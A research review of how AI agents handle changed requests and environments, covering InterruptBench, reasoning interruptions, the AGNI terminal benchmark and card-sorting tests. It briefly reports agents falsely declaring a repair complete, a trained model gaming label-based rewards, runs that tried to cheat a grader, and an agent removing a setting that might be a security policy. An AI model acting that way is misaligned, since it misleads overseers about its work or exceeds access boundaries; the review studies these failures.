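Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by whether it can undo them. Reading a file changes nothing, and deleting a newly created file restores the earlier state exactly. Cancelling a ticket may cost a fee, and a settled payment may be impossible to reverse. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, no agent can fully satisfy it. Tests of recovery should report such cases separately, although the agent may still be at fault if it should have asked before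 paying.

Zhai and colleagues also measure what a recovery requires, adding what it takes to undo earlier actions to the work the agent throws away. Their method returns to the point just before the first conflicting action that the agent can't exactly undo. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, this produced results about as good as starting again from scratch, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. Counting turns alone would not capture this difference or any cancellation fees.

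### Changes that arrive while an agent is working

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupt agents in the middle of web tasks, whereas in a conversation the user usually waits for the agent to finish its turn. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on five kinds of site, including a map, an online shop and a discussion forum. The agent first works through an altered version of the task without interruption. The researchers then replay its actions and insert a user message 60% of the way through. The message adds, corrects or withdraws a detail so that the request matches the original task, which has a known answer. The website stays as the agent left it.

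Zou and colleagues report the recovery curve described above, but count actions instead of turns and require the agent to complete the whole task. After the user added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. The figures were roughly 40% and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 33% and 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Three open-weight models completed about 23% to 30% within 30 actions. Most successful recoveries therefore came within ten actions, and another 20 actions helped little.

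The researchers also scored runs that never received the message against the final request. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Type of message | Success without the message | Success with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 13% | 55% |
| Corrects a detail | 2% | 54% |
| Withdraws a detail | 30% | 52% |

Corrections are the best test of whether the agent used the message, because it almost never succeeded without a correction. Withdrawals are less informative because an agent that still follows the withdrawn requirement can sometimes pass. IntentFlux avoids this problem by discarding such cases.

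Zou and colleagues didn't pair these runs with ones that had the complete request from the start, so we can't tell how much the interruption itself hurts performance. They don't report how people do on the interrupted tasks either, so we don't know whether ten actions is fast by human standards.

In one failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It had already entered a starting point and requested directions when the user said to start from Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. The agent could acknowledge the change and still report times for the old route, because it hadn't updated the "From" field. That acknowledgement would count as a recovery under AgentChangeBench's recovery rate. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and recalculated the route before answering.

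The timing of the message affected the models differently. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came 80% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42% with the same change in timing. Zou and colleagues suggest that larger models can reuse more of their earlier work, while smaller ones have more trouble correcting what they have already done.

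Zou and colleagues also tested requests that took three separate messages to correct. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with none of the messages to 42% with all three. Each message supplied information the agent needed, so the rise doesn't show that interruptions help. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. The researchers treat this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is one task.

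### Interrupting a model's reasoning

A user may also change the request while the model is still reasoning, before it has acted. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on maths and programming problems. They recorded a model's full reasoning, then cut it off between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. Some messages corrected the problem statement. In one programming task, for example, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to $y$, and the message changes the lowest score to 1.

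Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning. When it came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the reasoning expresses doubt about the correction and continues with the original problem. A language model labelled these cases, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and was rare in GPT-OSS.

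The way the correction was delivered probably explains part of the loss. The researchers inserted it between two tags in the model's own reasoning, where user messages don't usually appear, though they had warned the model to expect such updates. When they added a few sentences in the model's voice saying that the update came from the user, the loss disappeared on the two easier sets of maths problems, but the model still had trouble with harder maths and programming problems. Sending the correction as an ordinary user message also worked better than inserting it without the extra sentences.

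Because each correction restored a published problem, a model might have remembered the answer. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models the altered problems without a correction. The models' answers almost never matched the answers to the original problems, so memory is unlikely to explain the successes.

Other messages asked for an answer immediately or told the model to hurry. These produced two more kinds of failure:

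- **Reasoning leakage:** When the researchers forced a model to stop reasoning, it sometimes continued inside its answer, which could become ten times longer than normal. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning often appeared in comments in the code.
- **Panic:** When told to hurry, a model sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 30.5% of runs on competition maths problems when the message came 30% of the way through, but in only 4.6% when it came at 90%.

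In one case of panic, GPT-OSS was calculating the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. It had correctly counted 115 winning draws, one of which won the grand prize, so the chance was 1 in 115. After the message, it repeated the correct count but answered 1 in 105.

These results come mainly from open-weight models, because commercial interfaces don't let researchers edit a model's reasoning partway through. To get around this, Wu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its reasoning in the answer instead. All three kinds of failure appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so this is weak evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use.

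Continuing after a correction can still take less reasoning than starting again. With the extra sentences, GPT-OSS was about equally accurate on programming problems wherever the correction came, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of its length without an interruption. Abandoning a run at the 90% point and repeating it in full would take about 190%. Qwen3 still struggled with corrections on programming problems, so a fresh start may be worth the extra reasoning for that model.

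## Can models adapt when the environment no longer works as they expect?

A user who changes their destination from Lisbon to Porto tells the assistant, but when a booking site stops accepting the stored card, the assistant sees only a failed payment. Many other changes to the site, such as a new logo or a faster server, wouldn't affect how the assistant books the flight. A test of adaptation therefore has to separate changes that require the assistant to act differently from those that don't.

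### Novelty depends on the strategy

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate two things that people often run together. Dissimilarity measures how far the new world differs from what the agent has experienced, in ways related to the task. Regret measures how much the agent loses by acting as it does:

$$R = \ell(w, a) - \ell(w, a^*)$$

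Here $\ell(w,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in world $w$, and $a^*$ is the best action available there.

An environment can change while regret stays at zero. Boult and colleagues show this with CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. Their program predicts the result of each push before choosing one. They gave it the wrong value for gravity, which made its predictions wrong. As long as the error was within reasonable limits, the program balanced the pole just as well, presumably because the same push is usually best under either value.

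The same change can also affect one agent and not another, so *NovelGym* (2024), a benchmark for agents in changing worlds, treats novelty as relative to the agent and warns that comparisons need to control for this. Singh and colleagues define novelty more narrowly, relative to the strategy used in a particular successful run. In their example, the directory /workspace becomes read-only, which counts only because the successful run saved its output there.

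### Detecting, diagnosing and updating

Researchers studied this problem as open-world learning before language models could act as agents. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an underwater vehicle that enters unfamiliar water and starts veering to the right. It has to detect that its course differs from what it expected, find the cause, and update whatever part of its knowledge was wrong. The cause could be a cross current or a bent propeller, and if the vehicle picks the wrong one, it will correct the wrong thing. Thai, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, use similar steps for agents facing changes in a game's rules or in their own abilities.

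Langley proposed plotting an agent's performance over time and marking each change in the environment. Performance should drop at the mark and then recover. He also wanted to measure how long the agent takes to detect the change separately from how fast it improves afterwards, since different parts of the agent may be responsible for each.

He assumed that changes come without warning while the agent is operating, and that they last, so the agent has to permanently revise what it knows. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues go further in *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*, calling for systems that get better at handling disruption each time they meet it, as an immune system does.

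The main recent test of language models, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) from Singh and colleagues, is less demanding. The environment has already changed when the agent starts, and each run begins afresh. The agent has never used this particular machine before, so its expectations come from its training. AGNI therefore tests whether an agent can recover within one task, but not whether it would remember the lesson for the next.

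### How AGNI breaks a working strategy

AGNI works on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to process files, repair software or train models. GPT-5.5 does all the work of building the changes. Applied to the read-only directory, the steps are:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads these runs, along with a reference solution, and lists what they took for granted. One assumption might be that the agent can write to /workspace, which the instruction never promised.
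3. It proposes changes that would break an assumption, such as making /workspace read-only. It builds the modified environment and writes an adapted solution, which might restore write access before doing the original work. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same.
4. The pipeline runs both solutions. The original must fail and the adapted one must succeed. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts with only the original instruction, and at least one must succeed.
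5. GPT-5.5 reads the fresh attempts. It rejects the change if any run succeeded without adapting to it, or if any run tried to cheat the grader.

The four groups of changes affect what the agent observes, which tools it can use, what it may do, and how the environment responds. Changes that produce no obvious error are harder than those that do. In one task, the agent counts the lines in log files that contain words such as "ERROR". The modified environment stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search reports zero without raising an error.

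Singh and colleagues selected 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. They spread the pairs across levels of difficulty and realism, so the average drop in success depends partly on that mix and doesn't estimate how often real changes make agents fail. GPT-5.5 also rated the changes for realism, giving 72% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

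In the directory example, an agent passes by restoring write access, but the grader can't determine whether it should have, because an administrator may have locked the directory on purpose. In another task, the successful agent deleted a system-wide setting that stopped Python's package installer from searching for packages. This was reasonable because the user had asked for a working installer, but on a company's computers the same setting could be a security policy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating a constraint, and they suggest building similar tests of whether agents respect access boundaries.

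### How much success models lose

Let $P_{\text{base}}$ be a model's pass@1 on the original tasks and $P_{\text{novel}}$ its pass@1 on the changed ones. In a third version, the instruction states exactly what has changed but not what to do about it, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ is the pass@1 there. Singh and colleagues define the adaptation gap, the disclosure gain and the recovery fraction as

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

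Suppose a model solves 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed ones, and 71% of the changed ones when the instruction discloses the change. The gap is then 30 points, the gain is 21 points, and the recovery fraction is 21/30, or 0.7.

Seven models attempted every task five times in the same harness. The table gives each model's gap in points, followed in brackets by its pass@1 on the original and changed tasks.

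| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0% → 74.5%) | 21.5 (93.2% → 71.7%) | 9.1 (88.8% → 79.7%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5% → 61.9%) | 25.5 (65.0% → 39.5%) | 29.3 (75.9% → 46.6%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7% → 74.7%) | 25.3 (83.6% → 58.3%) | 12.4 (73.8% → 61.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4% → 74.2%) | 20.8 (70.2% → 49.3%) | 12.0 (66.0% → 54.0%) |
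| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6% → 29.4%) | 35.1 (52.7% → 17.6%) | 14.7 (28.0% → 13.3%) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9% → 35.5%) | 31.7 (48.3% → 16.6%) | 23.4 (40.0% → 16.6%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5% → 23.6%) | 22.1 (32.4% → 10.3%) | 14.3 (21.1% → 6.9%) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1% → 53.4%) | 26.0 (63.6% → 37.6%) | 16.5 (56.2% → 39.8%) |

Every model does worse on every set of changed tasks. Success on the original tasks also doesn't reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beats Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks, but trails both by more than 12 points after the changes.

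On Endless Terminals, disclosing the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. So the models could do much of the adapted work once they knew what was different. But disclosure means the agent doesn't have to notice the problem or find its cause, and it also lets the agent plan around the change from the start instead of abandoning a plan halfway. The recovery fraction can't show which of these helped.

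### Why the gap alone misleads

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solve almost the same share of changed tasks, 74.5% and 74.2%, so someone who needs work done on an unfamiliar machine would get about the same results from either. GPT-5.5 has a larger gap between original and changed tasks, 22.5 points compared with 15.1, almost entirely because it does better on the original tasks. Ranking the models by gap would therefore make DeepSeek look more adaptable.

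A weak model can also have a small gap because its original success rate is low. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's gap is only 2.3 points larger than DeepSeek's, but Mistral lost about two-thirds of its original success rate, while DeepSeek lost less than a fifth.

Dividing by the original success rate fixes this problem but not the first. By that measure, DeepSeek keeps 83% of its success on Endless Terminals and GPT-5.5 keeps 77%, even though they solve the same number of changed tasks. SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme on open-world learning, used a different ratio. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) applies it to an agent that plays Monopoly, dividing the agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before it. The denominator is the same for every agent, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would get the same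 score.

Each measure covers a different aspect of adaptation, so none can replace the others. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) separately reports how far performance falls before any adaptation, how well the agent eventually performs, how many interactions it needs to reach that level, and how well it performs after a single episode. For AGNI, readers need at least both success rates alongside the gap, and Singh and colleagues also recommend interpreting it this way.

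Even the two success rates aren't a fair comparison of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 solved some original tasks that DeepSeek couldn't, and the changed versions of those tasks may be especially hard. Comparing the models only on tasks that both reliably solve unchanged would help. Singh and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort and DeepSeek with its reasoning turned off, which makes DeepSeek's result more impressive.

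### Seeing the evidence without finding the cause

To find out where agents go wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. An agent recognises the change when it treats something as unexpected, diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a fix, and revises its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle.

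| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that recognise the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Runs that diagnose it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Runs that revise the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Runs that retry a failed approach | 9.8% | 40.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognise the change equally often. GPT-5.5 almost always goes on to find the cause, but Grok recognises the change without finding the cause in about a quarter of all runs. After retrying a failed approach, Grok also retries again at the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

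Two runs by GPT-OSS-120B show the difference between noticing a problem and diagnosing it. The task was to repair Python's package installer. In both runs, the agent got the installer running again but still couldn't install anything. In one, it inspected the configuration, found the setting that blocked searches and removed it. In the other, it attributed the error to an incompatible version of Python without checking, and declared the repair complete.

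Stronger models make this kind of mistake too. In the log file task, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious but repeated similar searches and reported zeros. GPT-5.4-mini inspected the files' raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the counts right.

Sometimes an agent gets past the obstacle without finding the cause, but this works less well. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 96% of runs where it diagnosed the change before revising its strategy, and in 68% of runs where it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. This doesn't prove that diagnosis causes success, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

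The labels have some limits. GPT-5.5 had access to what had changed and whether the run had passed, although it was instructed not to infer a diagnosis from a passing grade. It could credit a diagnosis only if the agent's visible reasoning or commands supported it, so the labels may undercount diagnoses by models that explain little. Grok ran without extended reasoning, which could have lowered its figures.

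### Tasks built from one model's habits

The changes target assumptions in GPT-5.5's runs, so another model might solve the same task differently and never meet the obstacle. Singh and colleagues checked this by matching each agent's commands against the tools and files that the change affected. Across the seven models and three sets, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks touched the affected part. At most 2.7% of any model's successful runs avoided it.

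This rules out the simplest form of the bias, because the other models did run into the changes. It doesn't prove that they relied on the same assumptions, since an agent can use a directory without needing to write to it. A few failures also have nothing to do with the change, such as the 10% of Grok's failed runs on TB-Lite that never touched the affected part.

A second bias could favour GPT-5.5. AGNI discards every original or changed task that GPT-5.5 fails in all eight attempts, including any that another model could have solved. That probably helps GPT-5.5 reach 97.0% on the original Endless Terminals tasks, and it may also raise its score on the changed ones. The check on commands can't detect this bias. Researchers could measure it by building a second set of tasks from another model's runs and keeping those that the other model can solve.

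### More time to reason

Singh and colleagues tested three models at different levels of reasoning effort, and two of them adapted better when they reasoned more. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. Its success on the original tasks rose by only 9.1 points, so the gap between the two shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3% on changed tasks, but its gap shrank only slightly, from 52.8 to 48.9 points.

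Kimi-2.6 solved the most changed tasks at medium effort (74.7%), compared with 65.5% with no extra reasoning and 70.8% at high effort. Its gap was smallest at low effort, so choosing the setting with the smallest gap would again have meant solving fewer changed tasks.

### Training in changed environments

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 8,000 terminal tasks. They compared GRPO, which rewards successful runs, with ECHO, which also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print. In two further GRPO experiments, they kept 4,000 of the original tasks and replaced the rest with changed ones. In one experiment, the changed tasks were versions of the 4,000 they kept (paired), and in the other, they were versions of other tasks (unpaired). All the test tasks were new to the model.

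| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, half changed, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, half changed, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Training with GRPO in ordinary environments improved the model's score by 20.6 points on original tasks but only 4.0 points on changed ones. Including changed environments in the training more than doubled its success on new changed tasks, with almost no loss on the original ones.

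ECHO raised success on changed tasks to 26.3% without training on any changed environments, nearly matching GRPO with changed tasks in training. The gap between its success on original and changed tasks is much larger, though, because it also did far better on the original tasks. Judged by that gap, ECHO made the untrained model worse at adapting, even though success on changed tasks rose almost fourfold.

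The gains carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, which comes from a different source. Success on its changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary GRPO to 5.0% with paired training, or about three more tasks out of 118. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 2.9% to 5.5%. AGNI generated the changes in both training and testing, so neither result shows that the models would handle changes generated another way any better.

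Stronger models were better at diagnosis, so Singh and colleagues tried to train that skill directly. They had Qwen3-8B label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels while still rewarding only success raised the score on changed tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%.

Rewarding the steps themselves helped little and sometimes hurt performance. One reward was for new fixes made after both a failure and a command labelled as diagnosing or revising. The model then used one of those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. It had learned to produce the labels more often, apparently without getting better at finding the cause.

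### Several kinds of change at once

AGNI introduces one change at a time. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines four difficulties in a small grid game. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door within a step limit, such as 200.

- It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and some tiles have effects that it must discover by trying them.
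- The surroundings change as hazards spread, the "weather" alters how reliably actions work, and the agent is sometimes moved to another square.
- Up to a fifth of what it sees may be wrong, and some of its moves fail.
- After step 100, its own abilities change, so that a move may fail more often or a scan may use more energy.

Each of five models played 50 games per grid size. The table gives the share they won.

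| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size, and suggest that different strategies suit different conditions. That may be true, but 50 games are too few to establish it convincingly. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, enough to account for much of the reordering among the top three.

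They also tested some difficulties separately, with five games per setting. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it every ten steps, and they interpret these moves as free exploration. But with five games, each result changes the win rate by 20 percentage points, and a model that normally wins half its games would win five in a row about 3% of the time. With four models and many settings, a few such streaks are likely by chance.

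GPT-5 mini took the fewest steps in its wins, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka see as a sign that it may have inferred an unstated goal of being efficient. But the average covers only games it won. On the 8 × 8 grid, GPT-5 mini won 11 of 50, and if those were the easy ones, it would look efficient without being so. The game is also a limited test of how models adapt to changing abilities. The four stronger models averaged between 23 and 85 steps per win, so many of their wins must have ended before the change at step 100.

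Unlike in AGNI, the agent reads in its instructions that the world may change over time and that observations may be misleading, so it has a reason to look for changes before it meets one. The main experiment also has no version with the difficulties switched off, so it can't provide an adaptation gap. A model that wins 40% of these games may be poor at adapting, or just poor at navigating a grid.

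## Do models shift rules as people do in psychological tests?

In AGNI, an agent has to give up a strategy it learned in training. Psychologists have long tested people by changing a rule partway through a task, after the person has learned that it works. They call it set-shifting when the person adopts a new rule because feedback shows that the old one no longer works. In studies of the Einstellung effect, by contrast, the learned solution still works, but people persist with it although a better one is available.

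### Card sorting and reversal learning

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches each card to one of four piles. Each card shows one to four copies of a shape, all in the same colour. A hidden rule sets whether cards must be matched by colour, shape or number, and the person learns only whether each match was right. After a run of right answers, the rule changes without warning.

Suppose the piles show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. In this shortened run, the rule changes after three trials:

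| Trial | Hidden rule | Card to sort | Person's choice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Two red crosses | Pile 2 (same number) | Wrong |
| 2 | Colour | Three green circles | Pile 2 (same colour) | Right |
| 3 | Colour | One blue star | Pile 4 (same colour) | Right |
| 4 | Shape | Four yellow triangles | Pile 3 (same colour) | Wrong |
| 5 | Shape | Two blue crosses | Pile 4 (same colour) | Wrong |
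| 6 | Shape | Four green crosses | Pile 3 (same shape) | Right |

The mistake in trial 5 is a perseverative error, meaning the person kept following a rule that no longer held. They also matched by colour in trial 4, but they had no reason yet to do anything else. Some researchers count both trials as perseverative errors and others count only trial 5, so error counts from different studies aren't always comparable.

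*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) calls the test the gold standard for measuring cognitive flexibility, and notes that it is sensitive to damage in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. But a low score can have causes other than perseveration, which means holding on to a rule for too long. A person may instead fail to work out the first rule, or lose track of a rule they had found.

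In reversal learning, a simpler test, a person repeatedly chooses between two buttons, one of which pays a coin. After a while, the other button starts paying instead.

| Trial | Button that pays | Person's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Coin |
| 2 | Left | Left | Coin |
| 3 | Right | Left | Nothing |
| 4 | Right | Left | Nothing |
| 5 | Right | Right | Coin |

The perseverative error here is in trial 4. Researchers use the task to measure how quickly people revise the value they give to a choice when it stops producing rewards. In many versions the better button gives a reward only most of the time, so a single loss may be bad luck, and someone who switches after every loss also does badly. Card sorting also requires the person to work out which feature matters and apply it to new cards, whereas in reversal learning the options stay the same. If the buttons swap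 back, a person who has pressed the left one throughout will start winning again without having adapted.

### Why two studies from 2025 disagree

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, turned the card sort into text and tested six open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The models sorted 102 cards in one long chat. The instructions gave an example of each rule and said that the rule would change. To reduce the influence of any particular wording, the researchers repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt.

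The models sorted 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, compared with the 70% to 80% the paper gives for people. For five of the six models, answers that fitted the previous rule were at least as common as correct ones. People typically need about two trials to find a new rule, but the models' accuracy didn't rise as they saw more cards under the same rule, and it fell over the whole conversation. The conversation's length alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because de Langis and colleagues found no such decline in a memory test with 168 questions in one chat. One difference between the tests is that the card-sorting chat accumulates answers that were correct under earlier rules.

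Hao and colleagues, by contrast, report that models match or exceed people. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 64-card version where the rule changes after ten right answers in a row, which complete a category. They gave the cards as pictures or as descriptions, and either asked for the answer alone or told the model to reason first. The table shows the average number of categories completed and, in brackets, the share of cards sorted correctly, derived from the paper's error counts.

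| | Images, answer only | Text, answer only | Images, with reasoning | Text, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 (35%) | 0.4 (38%) | 2.9 (69%) | 4.8 (84%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 (39%) | 0.3 (37%) | 2.5 (71%) | 4.6 (85%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 (57%) | 0.5 (39%) | 4.8 (85%) | 5.0 (87%) |

The 30 people in the study completed 4.7 categories on average and sorted 85% of the cards correctly.

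The two studies mostly agree when the models don't reason. In the column for text without reasoning, the three models sorted 37% to 39% of the cards correctly, well within the range that de Langis and colleagues found for quite different models under the same restriction. Reasoning more than doubled that share in all three models, so it is the best explanation for the disagreement, though confirming this would require running the six open models with reasoning as well.

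De Langis and colleagues deliberately left reasoning out. People take about a second per card, and the researchers argue that the test measures automatic thinking, so a model that reasons at length has an unfair advantage. That is a reasonable objection to calling the models superhuman. But a person can silently keep "it's colour now" in mind from one card to the next, while a model that may only output a digit has to work out the rule from the record of cards and feedback every time. The answer-only condition may therefore take away something that people have. The condition with reasoning seems more informative about whether a model can shift rules at all, and it is closer to how people now use these models.

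The input format affects performance, though less than reasoning does. Gemini and GPT-4o completed about two fewer categories when they had to read the cards from images. Misreading the images can't fully explain low scores, because Claude identified every colour, shape and number correctly and still completed almost no categories from images when it couldn't reason.

Hao and colleagues got their human figure by testing people aged 20 to 35 on a website that imitated the models' version of the task, while de Langis and colleagues took theirs from studies published between 1948 and 1997. The choice of figure makes little difference to the conclusions, since the answer-only models fall far below both. It would matter for a claim that a model narrowly beats people, because the two figures differ by at least five points.

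### What the scores leave out

A low count of perseverative errors can make a bad performance look good. In Hao and colleagues' version, the rule changes only after a model gets ten answers right in a row. Gemini made only 1.7 perseverative errors with images and no reasoning, compared with 6.8 in its best condition, because it almost never reached a rule change and so had no old rule to keep following.

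In its best condition, Claude made 6.3 perseverative errors, compared with 6.9 for people. Most of Claude's were unavoidable, because Hao and colleagues count the first mistake after each rule change and Claude went through five changes. Only about one of its errors could have been a failure to respond to feedback, so the test can hardly distinguish the best model from an attentive person.

The good results also depend on one sentence in the instructions. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would never combine features, as in "match by colour and shape together". Without that sentence, Gemini fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. The researchers suggest that performance in structured tasks may not carry over to more ambiguous situations. They report no such comparison for people, who might also have looked for complicated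 rules without the sentence.

Memorisation is less of a worry, because the results were much the same on a new version of the test. The card sort is famous, so Hao and colleagues wrote a version about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. It still has three features and changes rules in the same way, so a model could recognise the structure, but it couldn't simply repeat a remembered answer.

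Hao and colleagues go further and suggest that the models may resemble the brain in how they shift rules, because models told to act as if they had a particular impairment made mistakes like those of patients. This is weak support, since a model can act out a description of an impairment without having any counterpart to the damaged part of the brain, and the researchers accept that the performances may reflect stereotypes. The models also reacted very differently. When they were told to play someone with poor impulse control, Claude's score fell from 5.0 categories to 1.5, but GPT-4o's fell only from 4.6 to 4.2.

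### Newer models and ambiguous cards

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the card sort to ten more recent models, which could reason before answering, and to 11 people. The rule changes after five right answers in a row. The easy version uses the usual three features, and the hard version adds the card's background colour. The score rewards finding each rule quickly:

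$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{5}{g_i}$$

$N$ is the number of rules in the test, $n$ is the number completed, and $g_i$ is the number of guesses that rule $i$ took, including the five right ones. One wrong guess followed by five right ones gives 5/6, or about 0.83. Scoring much higher is hard, because the first guess after a rule change is nearly always wrong.

Models receive the whole history of cards and feedback at every turn, while people normally have to remember it. So Haznitrama and colleagues tested each person both with and without the history on screen.

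| | Text, easy | Text, hard | Images, easy | Images, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, without history | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People, with history | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

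In all four versions, GPT-5 scores higher than people who can't look back at the history and lower than people who can. The comparison with people who can look back is fairer, but the gaps there are only 0.01 to 0.03, and individual scores varied far more than that. Eleven people are too few to tell whether GPT-5 differs from an average participant.

These results fit the idea that models can shift rules when they reason, but they also show that reasoning isn't enough. Qwen3-VL-235B reasoned before answering and still scored 0.23 on the easiest version. Grok 4.1 Fast shifted rules as well as people did when the test was in text, but failed almost completely with images, so its low image scores are weak evidence about its flexibility.

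Low scores can also come from opposite faults. Haznitrama and colleagues count how often a model returns to a rule that feedback has ruled out since the last change, which excludes the unavoidable first mistake. GLM-4.5V looks mainly perseverative, but GLM-4.6V does not. On the hard text version, GLM-4.5V returned to a rejected rule in 68% of the turns where it was possible, but it never lost a rule once it had found it. GLM-4.6V, which scored 0.30 on the easy text version, returned to a rejected rule only 12% of the time, but it made mistakes in 31% of the turns after it had found the right one.

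A total score also doesn't show how a model narrows down the possible rules. Haznitrama and colleagues designed versions of the hard test that could help with this by controlling which cards are ambiguous. If a person matches a card with two red crosses to a pile with two red stars and is told "right", they still don't know whether colour or number counts. Someone who keeps both possibilities open will use the next card to tell them apart if they can, or at least won't be surprised when colour fails, but someone who has settled on colour will have to start again. In one version no cards are ambiguous, in another only the first card under a new rule is, and in a third all the cards after the first are. Haznitrama and colleagues report no separate results for these versions, so we can't yet tell from them whether models and people handle the uncertainty in the same way.

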